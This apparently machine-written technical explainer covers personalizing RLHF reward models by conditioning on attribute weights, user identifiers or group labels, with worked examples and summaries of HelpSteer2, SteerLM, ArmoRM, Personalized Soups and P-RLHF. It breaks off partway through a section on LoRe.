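# Personalizing reward models with attribute, user and group labels

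## Reward models, and what it means to condition one on a label

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train the AI system, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so an answer gets the same score whoever is asking. A personalized reward model also takes a label that specifies how much the user cares about named properties of an answer, which user it is, or which group the user belongs to.

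### From comparisons to a policy

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, uses a real comparison as its running example. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater chose the second. People often find choosing between two answers much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a large part of why developers collect choices.

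A choice is not a number, so something has to connect choices to scores. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the two answers, and r(x, A) for the score of A. The model assumes that

P(A chosen over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change any prediction, because only the gap matters.

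Developers usually build the scorer by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. They then train the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the log loss. The log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

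The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. Developers train it to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because without the penalty it ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They can also leave the policy unchanged, have it write several answers, and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses no separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so the pooling problem described next affects it too.

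### What pooling does to disagreement

The formula has no variable for the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, it implicitly assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism.

Suppose 70% of raters choose a short answer over a long one 90% of the time, and the other 30% choose the short one only 10% of the time. In the pooled data, the short answer is chosen with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The single model that best fits these data has a score gap of ln(0.66/0.34), which is also about 0.66. Because the gap is positive, the model ranks the short answer higher for everyone, including the raters who choose the long one 90% of the time. More data from the same mix of raters would only make the estimate of 0.66 more precise.

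The predicted probability is also wrong for every rater in the example, since none of them chooses the short answer 66% of the time. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, likewise argues that a model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who matches no actual one. The pooled log loss here is 0.64, hardly better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. A model given each rater's group would fit gaps of +2.2 and −2.2 and reduce the loss to 0.33.

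Knowing the group also improves accuracy. Always predicting the short answer is right 66% of the time overall and 10% of the time for the minority; conditioning on the group raises both figures to 90%. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives the general form. If z is the probability that a given user prefers the first answer, then the best prediction for a known user is right with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)], averaged over users. This is never less than max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), the best accuracy possible without knowing the user.

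Some disagreement is noise, and the standard way to model it is to give each rater a reliability parameter β, so the probability becomes σ(β(r(x, A) − r(x, B))). A careless rater has a β near zero. But a positive β scales the gap between the two rewards without reversing it, so this model would treat the 30% who want long answers as careless.

Pooling amounts to majority rule when there are two answers, but not necessarily when there are more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited data on pairs drawn uniformly, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and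 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival with probability 0.6. B loses to A but always beats C, so its average is 0.7, and B ranks first although a majority prefers A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting that reward models inherit.

Pooling also ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind such cases. Pooled choices depend on the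 average of the probabilities, not the average of the underlying utilities, and the two averages can favour different options because σ flattens out at both ends. If 60% of people choose A with probability 0.85 and 40% choose it with probability 0.01, A wins 51% of pooled comparisons, even though the average score gap is −0.80, in favour of B.

### A lower bound on the error of a single model

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, generalize the difference between 0.64 and 0.33. They suppose that the comparisons come from K groups, each with a Bradley–Terry model of its own. Their diversity assumption is that there is a constant ρ > 0 such that, for every prompt, each group supplies at least a share ρ of the comparisons. Then for any reward function r that ignores the group,

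L(r) ≥ 2ρK · E_x[Var_k(p̄_k(x))] + H.

Here L(r) is the log loss. For prompt x, p̄_k(x) is the probability that group k picks the first answer over the second, averaged over the pairs of answers that the policy writes. Var_k is the variance of these K averages with every group counted equally, and E_x averages over prompts. H is the randomness of choices within the groups, the loss that would remain even for a model that knew each group's true probabilities. A single model has a loss above H, and the excess grows with the distance between the groups and with the size of the smallest group. This is true for any r, so a bigger network doesn't remove the excess.

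In the example, K = 2, ρ = 0.3, and the variance of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.16. The first term is then 0.19 and H is 0.33, so the lower bound is 0.52. The best pooled model has a loss of 0.64, so the bound holds by a margin of 0.12.

This bound applies to log loss, not to ranking. If one group chooses the short answer 90% of the time and another chooses it 60% of the time, the variance is positive even though the same ranking suits both. The formula is also weaker than it looks, because it averages over pairs of answers before taking the variance, so opposite disagreements can cancel. If the policy writes both answers independently and they appear in random order, every group's average is one half and the penalty term is zero, however much the groups disagree. Taking the variance separately for each pair removes this problem, and the steps of the proof allow it.

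### Conditioning on a label

Conditioning a reward model means replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y, c), where y is an answer and c is a label. The rest of the Bradley–Terry model stays as it was:

P(A chosen over B | x, c) = σ(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c)).

The label has to change how the model weighs the features of an answer. If it only adds a bonus b(c) to every score, the bonus cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, and the model makes the same predictions as the pooled model. In the example, c must make length lower an answer's score for one group and raise it for the other.

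The label c can be a list of weights w_j, one for each attribute. An attribute is a named property of an answer, such as verbosity or correctness. If a_j(x, y) is the answer's rating on attribute j, the simplest conditioned score is the weighted sum Σ w_j a_j(x, y). Someone who likes short answers has a negative weight on verbosity.

The variable c can also be a user identifier, a code that links all the comparisons one person has made and carries no other information. The model has to learn that person's preferences from those comparisons. It has learned nothing about the preferences of a person who was not in the training data, which is the new-user problem.

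Finally, c can be a group label, which is a category fixed before training, such as country, age band or religion. A new user who states their age band has a usable label immediately, but the label helps only if preferences vary with age. If every age band contains the same 70/30 mix of tastes, a model conditioned on age predicts 0.66 in each band, so the label doesn't improve its predictions.

### Where the label enters the model

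A label can be something the reward model learns to predict. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models whose last layer outputs five numbers, each predicting people's ratings of one attribute. Any personalization happens after training, when someone chooses how to weight the five numbers.

A model can also take the label as an input. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) converts a user identifier and any text describing the user into a list of numbers (an embedding), then combines it with the embedding of the input text. A user without an identifier gets a generic embedding.

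The third arrangement uses the label to select among separately trained models. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) includes one reward model per user as a baseline, which performs poorly when each user has given few answers because each model learns only from its own user's data. Training one model per group lets users in the same group share data. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorted 21 workers into two clusters and trained a model for each. These models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, against 52.1% for a single pooled model. This evidence is weak because there were so few workers and all three models performed close to chance.

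### Prompts and inferred groups

Writing "this user likes short answers" into the policy's prompt changes the policy's input but not the reward model, so the result depends on what the policy already associates with that description. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model can respond to a demographic prompt by relying on stereotypes instead of observed preferences. A conditioned reward model learns the association between label and preference from recorded choices.

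The two operations are linked in training, because a policy trained on r(x, y, c) must also receive c. Otherwise it can at best maximize the average score over all labels, and the majority's preferences again outweigh the minority's. Best-of-N sampling doesn't require giving the policy c, since the reward model can apply the label when it scores the policy's answers.

Recorded labels also differ from variables inferred from choices. Identifiers, countries and attribute ratings are in the data before training begins, whereas *MiCRo* estimates its hidden groups from the comparisons. How much can be estimated this way depends on what the comparisons contain. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that, when raters differ, pairwise choices alone do not identify the distribution of their preferences, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

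In the example, the 66% share for the short answer could come from the divided population, or from a uniform one in which everyone picks the short answer 66% of the time. One anonymous choice per person isn't enough to tell which. But if each person makes the same kind of choice twice and an identifier links the two records, the two choices agree 82% of the time in the divided population (0.9² + 0.1²) and 55% of the time in the uniform one (0.66² + 0.34²). The identifier is therefore informative, even though the code itself doesn't describe the person.

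### Three datasets

Much of the experimental work uses three datasets. HelpSteer2 contains 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Its labels describe the answers, rating each from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues discarded answers whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, so the data mostly lacks strong disagreement between raters.

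Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Researchers can turn these scores into comparisons between answers. Each score is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and to a profile with demographic details, stated preferences and a self-written description, so PRISM can supply both user identifiers and group labels.

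*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset collected at Meta that has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, the annotator picked one of four answers. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which matters a good deal for any method that learns from one person's choices. The paper also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, which recruited participants through the polling firm YouGov and used a fixed set of 60 prompts.

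## Conditioning on annotated attributes of the answer

In the weighted sum of attribute ratings from the previous section, only the weights differ from user to user. The ratings come from a model that learns from annotators' ratings to predict a vector s(x, y), with one number per attribute, for any answer. With the user's weights in a vector w, the score is

r(x, y, w) = w · s(x, y).

### How weights reverse a ranking

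Suppose answer A has a predicted helpfulness of 3 and a predicted verbosity of 1, while answer B has 3.5 and 4. A user with weights (1, −0.5) values helpfulness and dislikes length. For this user, A scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and B scores 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so A ranks first. For a second user with weights (1, 0.5), the scores are 3.5 and 5.5, so B ranks first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first user picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and the second with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. If the helpfulness weight stays at 1, A ranks first whenever the verbosity weight is below −1/6, so a fairly mild dislike of length is enough to put A ahead.

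Changing w does not require retraining the model. Users can set the weights themselves, for instance with sliders, so a new user has a usable label immediately. A developer can also fit w to a user's past comparisons by logistic regression, which takes the differences between the two answers' ratings as inputs and has only five unknowns if there are five attributes.

The choice depends on w · (s(x, A) − s(x, B)), so an attribute on which the two answers rate equally has no effect, however much the user cares about it. The score is also linear in each rating, so it can't represent a preference for the middle of a scale. No weight fits someone who prefers a verbosity of 2 to both 1 and 3, because a positive weight favours 3 and a negative one favours 1. Adding the square of the rating as an attribute solves this, since 4s − s² is largest at s = 2, but the developer has to think of adding it.

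### The HelpSteer2 reward model

Wang and colleagues built s(x, y) from a pretrained language model, using Meta's Llama 3 70B in one version and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B in another. The model reads the prompt and the answer, and its final layer produces a vector h at the token that ends the answer. A new linear layer multiplies h by a five-row matrix to produce the five predicted ratings. Training minimizes the mean squared error, the average of (ŝ_j − s_j)², where s_j is the annotators' rating on attribute j and ŝ_j is the prediction. If the annotators rated an answer 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity and the model predicted 2.5 and 2, the squared errors would be 0.25 and 1.

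The regression model is trained to match ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 rather than comparisons between answers, so its scores are comparable across prompts. A Bradley–Terry model is trained only on the gaps between scores, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. Wang and colleagues also argue that separate outputs keep length apart from quality. A model trained only on choices can learn that longer answers tend to win and include this in its single score, whereas the regression model scores verbosity separately.

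On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, the Llama version reached 88.8%. The same base model reached 79.1% with data from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer ratings. Those ratings cover the same five attributes, so the rating format alone cannot explain the higher score.

RewardBench marks the same answer in each pair as correct for everyone, so a high score on it is not evidence of personalization. When Wang and colleagues used the model to train policies by reinforcement learning, they weighted its outputs 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, and zero for complexity and verbosity. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones in RewardBench. The outputs could have been weighted differently for different users, but this experiment used only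 one weighting.

### Giving the attributes to the policy

SteerLM (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from the same company, puts the attributes into the policy's input and does not use reinforcement learning. It has four steps.

1. They train a model to predict attribute ratings from a prompt and an answer. They used seven of the Open Assistant labels, among them quality, humor, creativity and toxicity, and rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 9. This first version is a language model that writes the ratings out as text.
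2. That model rates the answers in other datasets, including about 349,000 conversations that had no attribute labels. This adds variety, and it smooths over differences between strict and lenient annotators.
3. They fine-tune a policy to reproduce each answer given the prompt and the answer's ratings v, minimizing −Σ log P(y_t | v, x, y_<t), where y_t is the t-th token of the answer. The policy thus learns from bad answers too, because each comes with a low rating attached.
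4. The policy writes new answers with the requested quality set to 9, the first model rates them, and the policy trains again on the results. The training label is the rating an answer received, so an answer that missed its target still becomes a correct example of something else.

A SteerLM user requests attribute levels instead of supplying weights. This lets the user ask for medium length, which a linear score cannot express, but not specify how much helpfulness they would give up to get it.

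Dong and colleagues used one setting for everyone in their automatic evaluation, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and all other attributes at 0. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 prompts, and their 43-billion-parameter model's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's. This was a respectable result in 2023, but it measures general quality.

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the attributes themselves. They replaced the text-writing predictor with a regression layer, which worked better, and dropped the fourth step, which had added little. Then they retrained the policy, leaving out one attribute at a time. In the table below, MT Bench is a general helpfulness score assigned by GPT-4, and TruthfulQA measures factual accuracy. They use perplexity to approximate incoherence, so lower is better. The reading level is a US school grade.

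| Attribute removed | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading level | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

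Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy makes effective use of each attribute, because removing one worsens the corresponding measure. The table supports this well for complexity and verbosity. Removing complexity lowered the reading level more than removing any other attribute did, and removing verbosity shortened answers the most. The evidence is weaker for correctness and coherence, because truthfulness fell further without the verbosity label than without the correctness label, and perplexity rose more without helpfulness than without coherence.

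The same team also varied one attribute at a time. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity moved the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1, about half a school year. By these measures, length is evidently much easier to steer than difficulty. No users judged whether the steered answers suited them better.

Nothing in the original training procedure forces the policy to deliver the levels it receives. SteerLM 2.0, introduced along with HelpSteer2, addresses this with Bayes' rule. If P(a | x, y) is the probability that answer y has ratings a, and P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary policy writes y, then the ideal steered policy is

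P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x).

The reward model supplies the first factor, once each predicted rating is converted into probabilities over the possible levels, and an ordinary fine-tuned model supplies the second. For each of 20,000 prompts, the steered policy writes ten answers, and training shifts its probabilities towards those the formula gives. Two rounds of this training raised the MT Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28. But Wang and colleagues trained for only one combination of levels, the one they expected to give good answers, so they did not measure whether the new method follows requests for other combinations more closely.

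*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a less successful independent attempt at SteerLM, in which the policy drifted far from the starting model and reached a very large perplexity. That version used different feedback and training from the original, so the original may not have the same problem. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the format as a baseline. It fine-tunes a small model on about 361,000 conversations, with a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels placed before the question.

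### Weights that come from the prompt

A fixed weighting is awkward even when all users agree, because safety should count heavily when someone asks about poisons and hardly at all when someone asks for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a model that learns to set the weighting according to the prompt.

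Its first stage resembles HelpSteer2's. A linear layer on top of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model predicts 19 ratings, which come from eight datasets and cover attributes such as honesty, safety and code readability. Most answers have only a few of these ratings, and the loss skips the missing ones. Near-duplicates such as the two helpfulness ratings stay separate, because about 200 American annotators produced one and GPT-4 produced the other, under different instructions.

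In the second stage, a small network g, called the gate, takes the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The score is g(x) · s′(x, y), where s′ contains the ratings corrected for verbosity. Most of the 19 ratings rose with the answer's length, so the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, s′_i = s_i − λ_i s_verbosity, and chose λ_i so that s′_i no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They trained the gate on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and left the rest of the model unchanged.

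ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), while the score on easy chat questions fell slightly. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's contribution, because ArmoRM also added the 19 ratings, the length correction and more training data.

The gate g does not take the user as input, so two people who send the same prompt get the same weights. ArmoRM is therefore a pooled model in the sense of the previous section, though easier to interpret. Its weights also cannot be negative, so no setting of the gate can reproduce users such as the one above with weights (1, −0.5). The length correction penalizes verbosity, but by the same amount for everyone. Taken literally, it also reduces the verbosity output to zero, so the model cannot reward length for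 its own sake.

Some evidence suggests that ArmoRM's 19 outputs affect how the network computes its score. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for examining the internals of reward models, measured how deep in the network the score gap between two answers reaches half its final size. In a single-score model, this happened about 90% of the way through for every kind of pair. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to the multi-output design, but the comparison can't establish that because the two models also differ in their training.

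Researchers can create artificial users by putting their own weights on ArmoRM's outputs. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixed pairs of the 19 outputs to create preferences for training, then tested policies on five outputs, three of which were not used in training. This is an easy way to check whether a method still works when preferences change. However, the artificial users' preferences follow r = w · s(x, y) by construction, so a personalization method that assumes the same formula has an advantage with them that it may not have with people.

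### Conflicting preferences and merged policies

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim et al., 2023) was an early attempt to train for users who want opposite things. It defined three dimensions with two opposing preferences each. An answer could suit a primary-school pupil or only a PhD student in the field, be concise or exhaustive, and be friendly or unfriendly. Taking one preference from each dimension gives eight combinations, each of which stood in for a kind of user.

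Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers to each of 10,000 prompts by a single criterion, such as which was more concise. These labels are comparisons instead of ratings, but they also give one reward per attribute for the developer to combine. They also trained the reward model on a neutral answer and one written to the opposite preference, because training on two answers that both fit the criterion had proved less robust. One reward model that received the criterion as text worked better than a separate model for each criterion. Jang and colleagues suspect that separately trained models score answers on scales that are hard to reconcile.

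The paper then compares two ways of obtaining a policy for each combination. The prompted multi-objective method trains one policy on all eight combinations. It appends the three preference descriptions to the prompt, scores the answer on each preference, and uses the average score as the reward. Personalized Soups trains six policies, one per preference, each maximizing its own reward. When a user asks for a combination, the system averages the parameters of the three relevant policies and answers with the merged network. Averaging parameters isn't equivalent to averaging rewards, so only testing can show whether the merged network satisfies all three preferences.

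With two preferences in each of d dimensions, Soups trains 2d policies to cover 2^d combinations. That is 6 policies for 8 combinations with three dimensions, and 20 for 1,024 with ten. To add a preference, Soups trains one more policy and keeps the old ones unchanged, while a method that must see every combination in training has to train again. The comparison with 2^d assumes that the alternative must see every combination. Jang and colleagues trained the prompted policy on all of them, so their results don't show how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

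The test used 50 prompts and all eight combinations. For each pair of methods, a judge compared the answers on each of the three dimensions separately, and the method that won more dimensions than the other won the contest. Each row in the tables gives the percentage of contests, excluding ties, that the row's method won against the method in each column. "Base" is the starting model with no mention of preferences, "RLHF" is ordinary training on general preference, and "Prompting" only describes the preferences to the base model. "Multitask" is fine-tuning on the answers GPT-4 picked, and "Prompted RL" is the prompted multi-objective method.

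With GPT-4 as the judge:

| | Base | RLHF | Prompting | Multitask | Prompted RL | Soups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 44.5 | 46.0 | 43.0 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 44.0 |
| RLHF | 55.5 | – | 37.8 | 39.0 | 40.5 | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| Prompting | 54.1 | 62.2 | – | 48.1 | 49.1 | 45.0 | 51.7 |
| Multitask | 57.0 | 61.0 | 51.9 | – | 48.4 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Prompted RL | 53.4 | 59.5 | 50.9 | 51.6 | – | 47.0 | 52.5 |
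| Soups | 59.9 | 54.9 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 53.0 | – | 55.2 |

With 24 crowdworkers as the judges:

| | Base | RLHF | Prompting | Multitask | Prompted RL | Soups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 46.6 | 47.2 | 41.4 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| RLHF | 53.4 | – | 52.7 | 44.2 | 38.2 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| Prompting | 52.8 | 47.3 | – | 42.3 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| Multitask | 58.6 | 55.8 | 57.7 | – | 43.5 | 45.5 | 52.2 |
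| Prompted RL | 62.7 | 61.8 | 56.3 | 56.5 | – | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Soups | 60.6 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 54.6 | 43.8 | – | 55.3 |

Both methods beat ordinary RLHF and plain prompting under either judge, which is the main evidence that training on separate attributes helps. The judges disagree about which of the two is better. Soups won 53.0% of its comparisons with the prompted method when GPT-4 judged and 43.8% when people did. Fifty prompts and eight combinations give at most 400 comparisons per pair of methods, so the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4's preference is therefore within sampling error, and the human preference is a little outside it. GPT-4 also labelled the training data. Jang and colleagues chose which version of each policy to test by its average reward on the same 50 prompts, which probably inflates the trained methods' results.

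A further experiment added "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the style dimension, making 16 combinations. Soups needed two new policies, while the prompted method had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. Soups won 59.1% of their comparisons, with GPT-4 as the only judge. Personalization also lowered general helpfulness as judged by GPT-4, which ranked ordinary RLHF first and plain prompting last.

### Criteria written as text

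Personalized Soups expressed preferences as sentences and used one reward model for all of them. This suggests replacing the fixed list of attributes with a label z that can be any text, and scoring answers with r(x, y, z). A developer can then add a criterion by writing it down instead of collecting another set of ratings. But the model has to infer what the text implies for the two answers being compared, and it may do this badly or not at all.

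It is hard to test whether a model uses z, because a model that ignores z can still do well if the criterion usually favours the answer most people would like anyway. Pitis and colleagues (2024) say in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that an earlier dataset of criteria had this weakness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which every criterion has a counterpart that reverses the preference between the same two answers. A model that ignores the criterion gets exactly half of these right. The examples are deliberately clear-cut, so success on them shows that a model uses the criterion, but not that it can apply it with much subtlety.

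Users have many preferences, most of which are irrelevant to a given question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can identify the relevant ones. It combines 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international poll on matters such as religion, authority and trust, with 16 sets of style preferences (verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, warm or cold) to create 288 artificial users. For 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote answers that lean towards opposite values, then rewrote them in the different styles. Each question has six kinds of answer pairing, differing in values, style or both, for a total of 165,888 comparisons.

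Two conventional reward models and four general language models acting as judges each read a user's profile and picked the answer that user should prefer. The full profile contains about 200 value statements and four style statements. The best model was right less than 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with more than 99% when it received only the relevant statements.

The 99% is partly a result of selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only items that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly when given just the relevant lines. This filter doesn't explain the low figure with the full profile. It guarantees that the answers contain the needed cues, so the errors come largely from failing to pick out or apply the right lines. The weighted sum of ratings avoids this problem because an attribute on which two answers don't differ cancels when their scores are subtracted, whereas a model reading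 200 sentences has to work out which one is relevant.

When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the instructions did not specify which mattered more, all six models tended to favor style. The gap averaged 33 percentage points. It persisted when the profile held four statements of each kind, so the number of value statements does not explain it. Whether this preference is an error depends on the user, who may care more about a readable answer than about one that shares their view of national pride. An artificial profile has no real user whose priorities could settle the question, but a weight vector would require someone to specify how much values and style each matter.

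Without a profile, most of the models favoured long, cold and difficult prose, and all favoured secular answers, so a written preference for the opposite has to overcome a default. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini when the profile gave values, but did not improve it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran with its thinking mode off. These models are small or older by the standards of late 2026, so the 75% figure doesn't show the limits of current judges.

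### Attributes that rise and fall together

Weights on attributes are useful only if the attributes can vary separately. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. If ratings were normally distributed, a user who cares only about helpfulness and one who cares only about correctness would rank a random pair of answers differently about 11% of the time (arccos(0.943)/π). For helpfulness and verbosity, whose correlation is 0.06, the figure is 48%. On this data, then, adding a correctness weight to a helpfulness weight does little to distinguish users, while adding a verbosity weight can.

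Correlation also makes the weights hard to learn. In a linear regression with two inputs correlated at 0.943, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − 0.943²), or about nine times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. The same precision would therefore require roughly nine times as many comparisons, and logistic regression on a user's choices behaves similarly. The predictions can still be good, since a wrong split between the two weights barely changes the total. Swapping the 0.65 and 0.8 in HelpSteer2's own weighting, for example, would produce score changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 1.8 for the two terms together. A poorly estimated split becomes a problem when a policy trained on the score begins to write answers unlike those in the data, such as accurate ones that miss the point of the question, because the scores of those answers depend on the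 split.

Correctness and helpfulness overlap partly because of how they are defined and partly because of the answers being rated. The original HelpSteer guidelines, on which HelpSteer2's are based, define a correct answer as one that is free of mistakes and covers everything the instruction required, and that coverage is a large part of being helpful. The correlation was 0.85 in the original dataset, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it rose in HelpSteer2 because the newer answers were nearly all coherent, leaving factual accuracy as the main thing that made one more helpful than another. A developer who wants separate weights for correctness and helpfulness would need narrower definitions, and answers chosen to score high on one and low on the other.

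### Users whose weights change with the task

Someone may want a one-line reply when checking a date and a long one when learning to prove a theorem. If this person's weights are (1, −0.5) for lookups and (1, 0.5) for lessons, and the two kinds of request are equally common, the average weights are (1, 0). Under these weights, answer A from the earlier example scores 3 and answer B scores 3.5. A model that uses the average therefore always ranks B higher, which is right for the lessons and wrong for the lookups. It pools one person's preferences across tasks, just as an ordinary reward model pools preferences across a population.

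ArmoRM's gate varies the weights by prompt but not by person, while a fixed w for each user varies them only by person. A developer could multiply the two, giving attribute j the weight g_j(x) · u_j, where u_j is the user's own number. A person's dislike of length could then count for more on some prompts than on others. This wouldn't help in the example, because g_j is never negative, so the verbosity weight would have the same sign for every task. The general solution is a weight w_j(x, u) that depends freely on both prompt and user, but learning it requires comparisons from the same person on each kind of task. A written criterion such as "short for facts, long for lessons" doesn't require such data, but the model has to recognize which kind of request it has, and the user has to have noticed the pattern and written it down.

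## Conditioning on the identity of the user

Someone has to decide which attributes matter before annotators can rate them. Conditioning on a user identifier makes this step unnecessary, because the reward model fits a vector to all the comparisons that share an identifier, and nobody has to specify what the vector's numbers represent.

### A vector for each user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* calls its method P-RLHF. The vector for user i is

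e_i = e_0 + o_i,

where e_0 is the same for everyone and o_i is the user's own offset. The system places this vector in front of the prompt, where it takes up the space of ten tokens in most of the experiments, and trains the policy by direct preference optimization. The reward model is therefore implicit. An answer scores highly for a user if the personalized policy makes it more probable than the starting model did.

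Training uses every comparison twice, once with the user's own vector and once with e_0 alone. The second use fits e_0 to the pooled preferences, which the policy uses for new users. A variant replaces each user's offset with a weighted combination of K shared vectors, so each user needs only K weights.

In one experiment, the researchers simulated ten annotators choosing between summaries of Reddit posts. Seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. P-RLHF learned to write long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The paper counts the empty summaries as correct, since the reward of a user who always picks the shorter answer is highest at length zero. The method separated opposite preferences without any description of them. But a real person who prefers the shorter of two summaries presumably still wants a summary, so the result also shows how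 far a reward can extrapolate beyond the choices used to train it.

In the experiment on comparisons from Personalized Soups, each of the six preferences counted as one user. GPT-4 preferred P-RLHF's answers to an ordinary DPO model's 91% of the time. It also preferred P-RLHF's answers 70% of the time over those of a model with the preference written in its prompt, although P-RLHF was not given a description of the preference.

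The PRISM experiment used real choices for training, but GPT-4o judged the results by role-playing each participant. P-RLHF won 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons with an ordinary DPO model that received the same written profiles. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so evenly matched models would each score above 50% if there were any ties. Half of the 20 test users were absent from the training data. The policy had only the generic embedding e_0 and a profile for them, so any gain on those users can't come from conditioning on their identity. A version without profiles won 51% of the same 76 comparisons and 65% of 256 comparisons from 70 users.

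### Shared directions and personal weights

Most other methods give each user a short list of weights on directions that all users share. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, took the idea from recommender systems. Such a system arranges ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and assumes that a few underlying factors explain the whole table. A language model can write far too many answers for each to have a column, so LoRe computes an answer's factors from its text:

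r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

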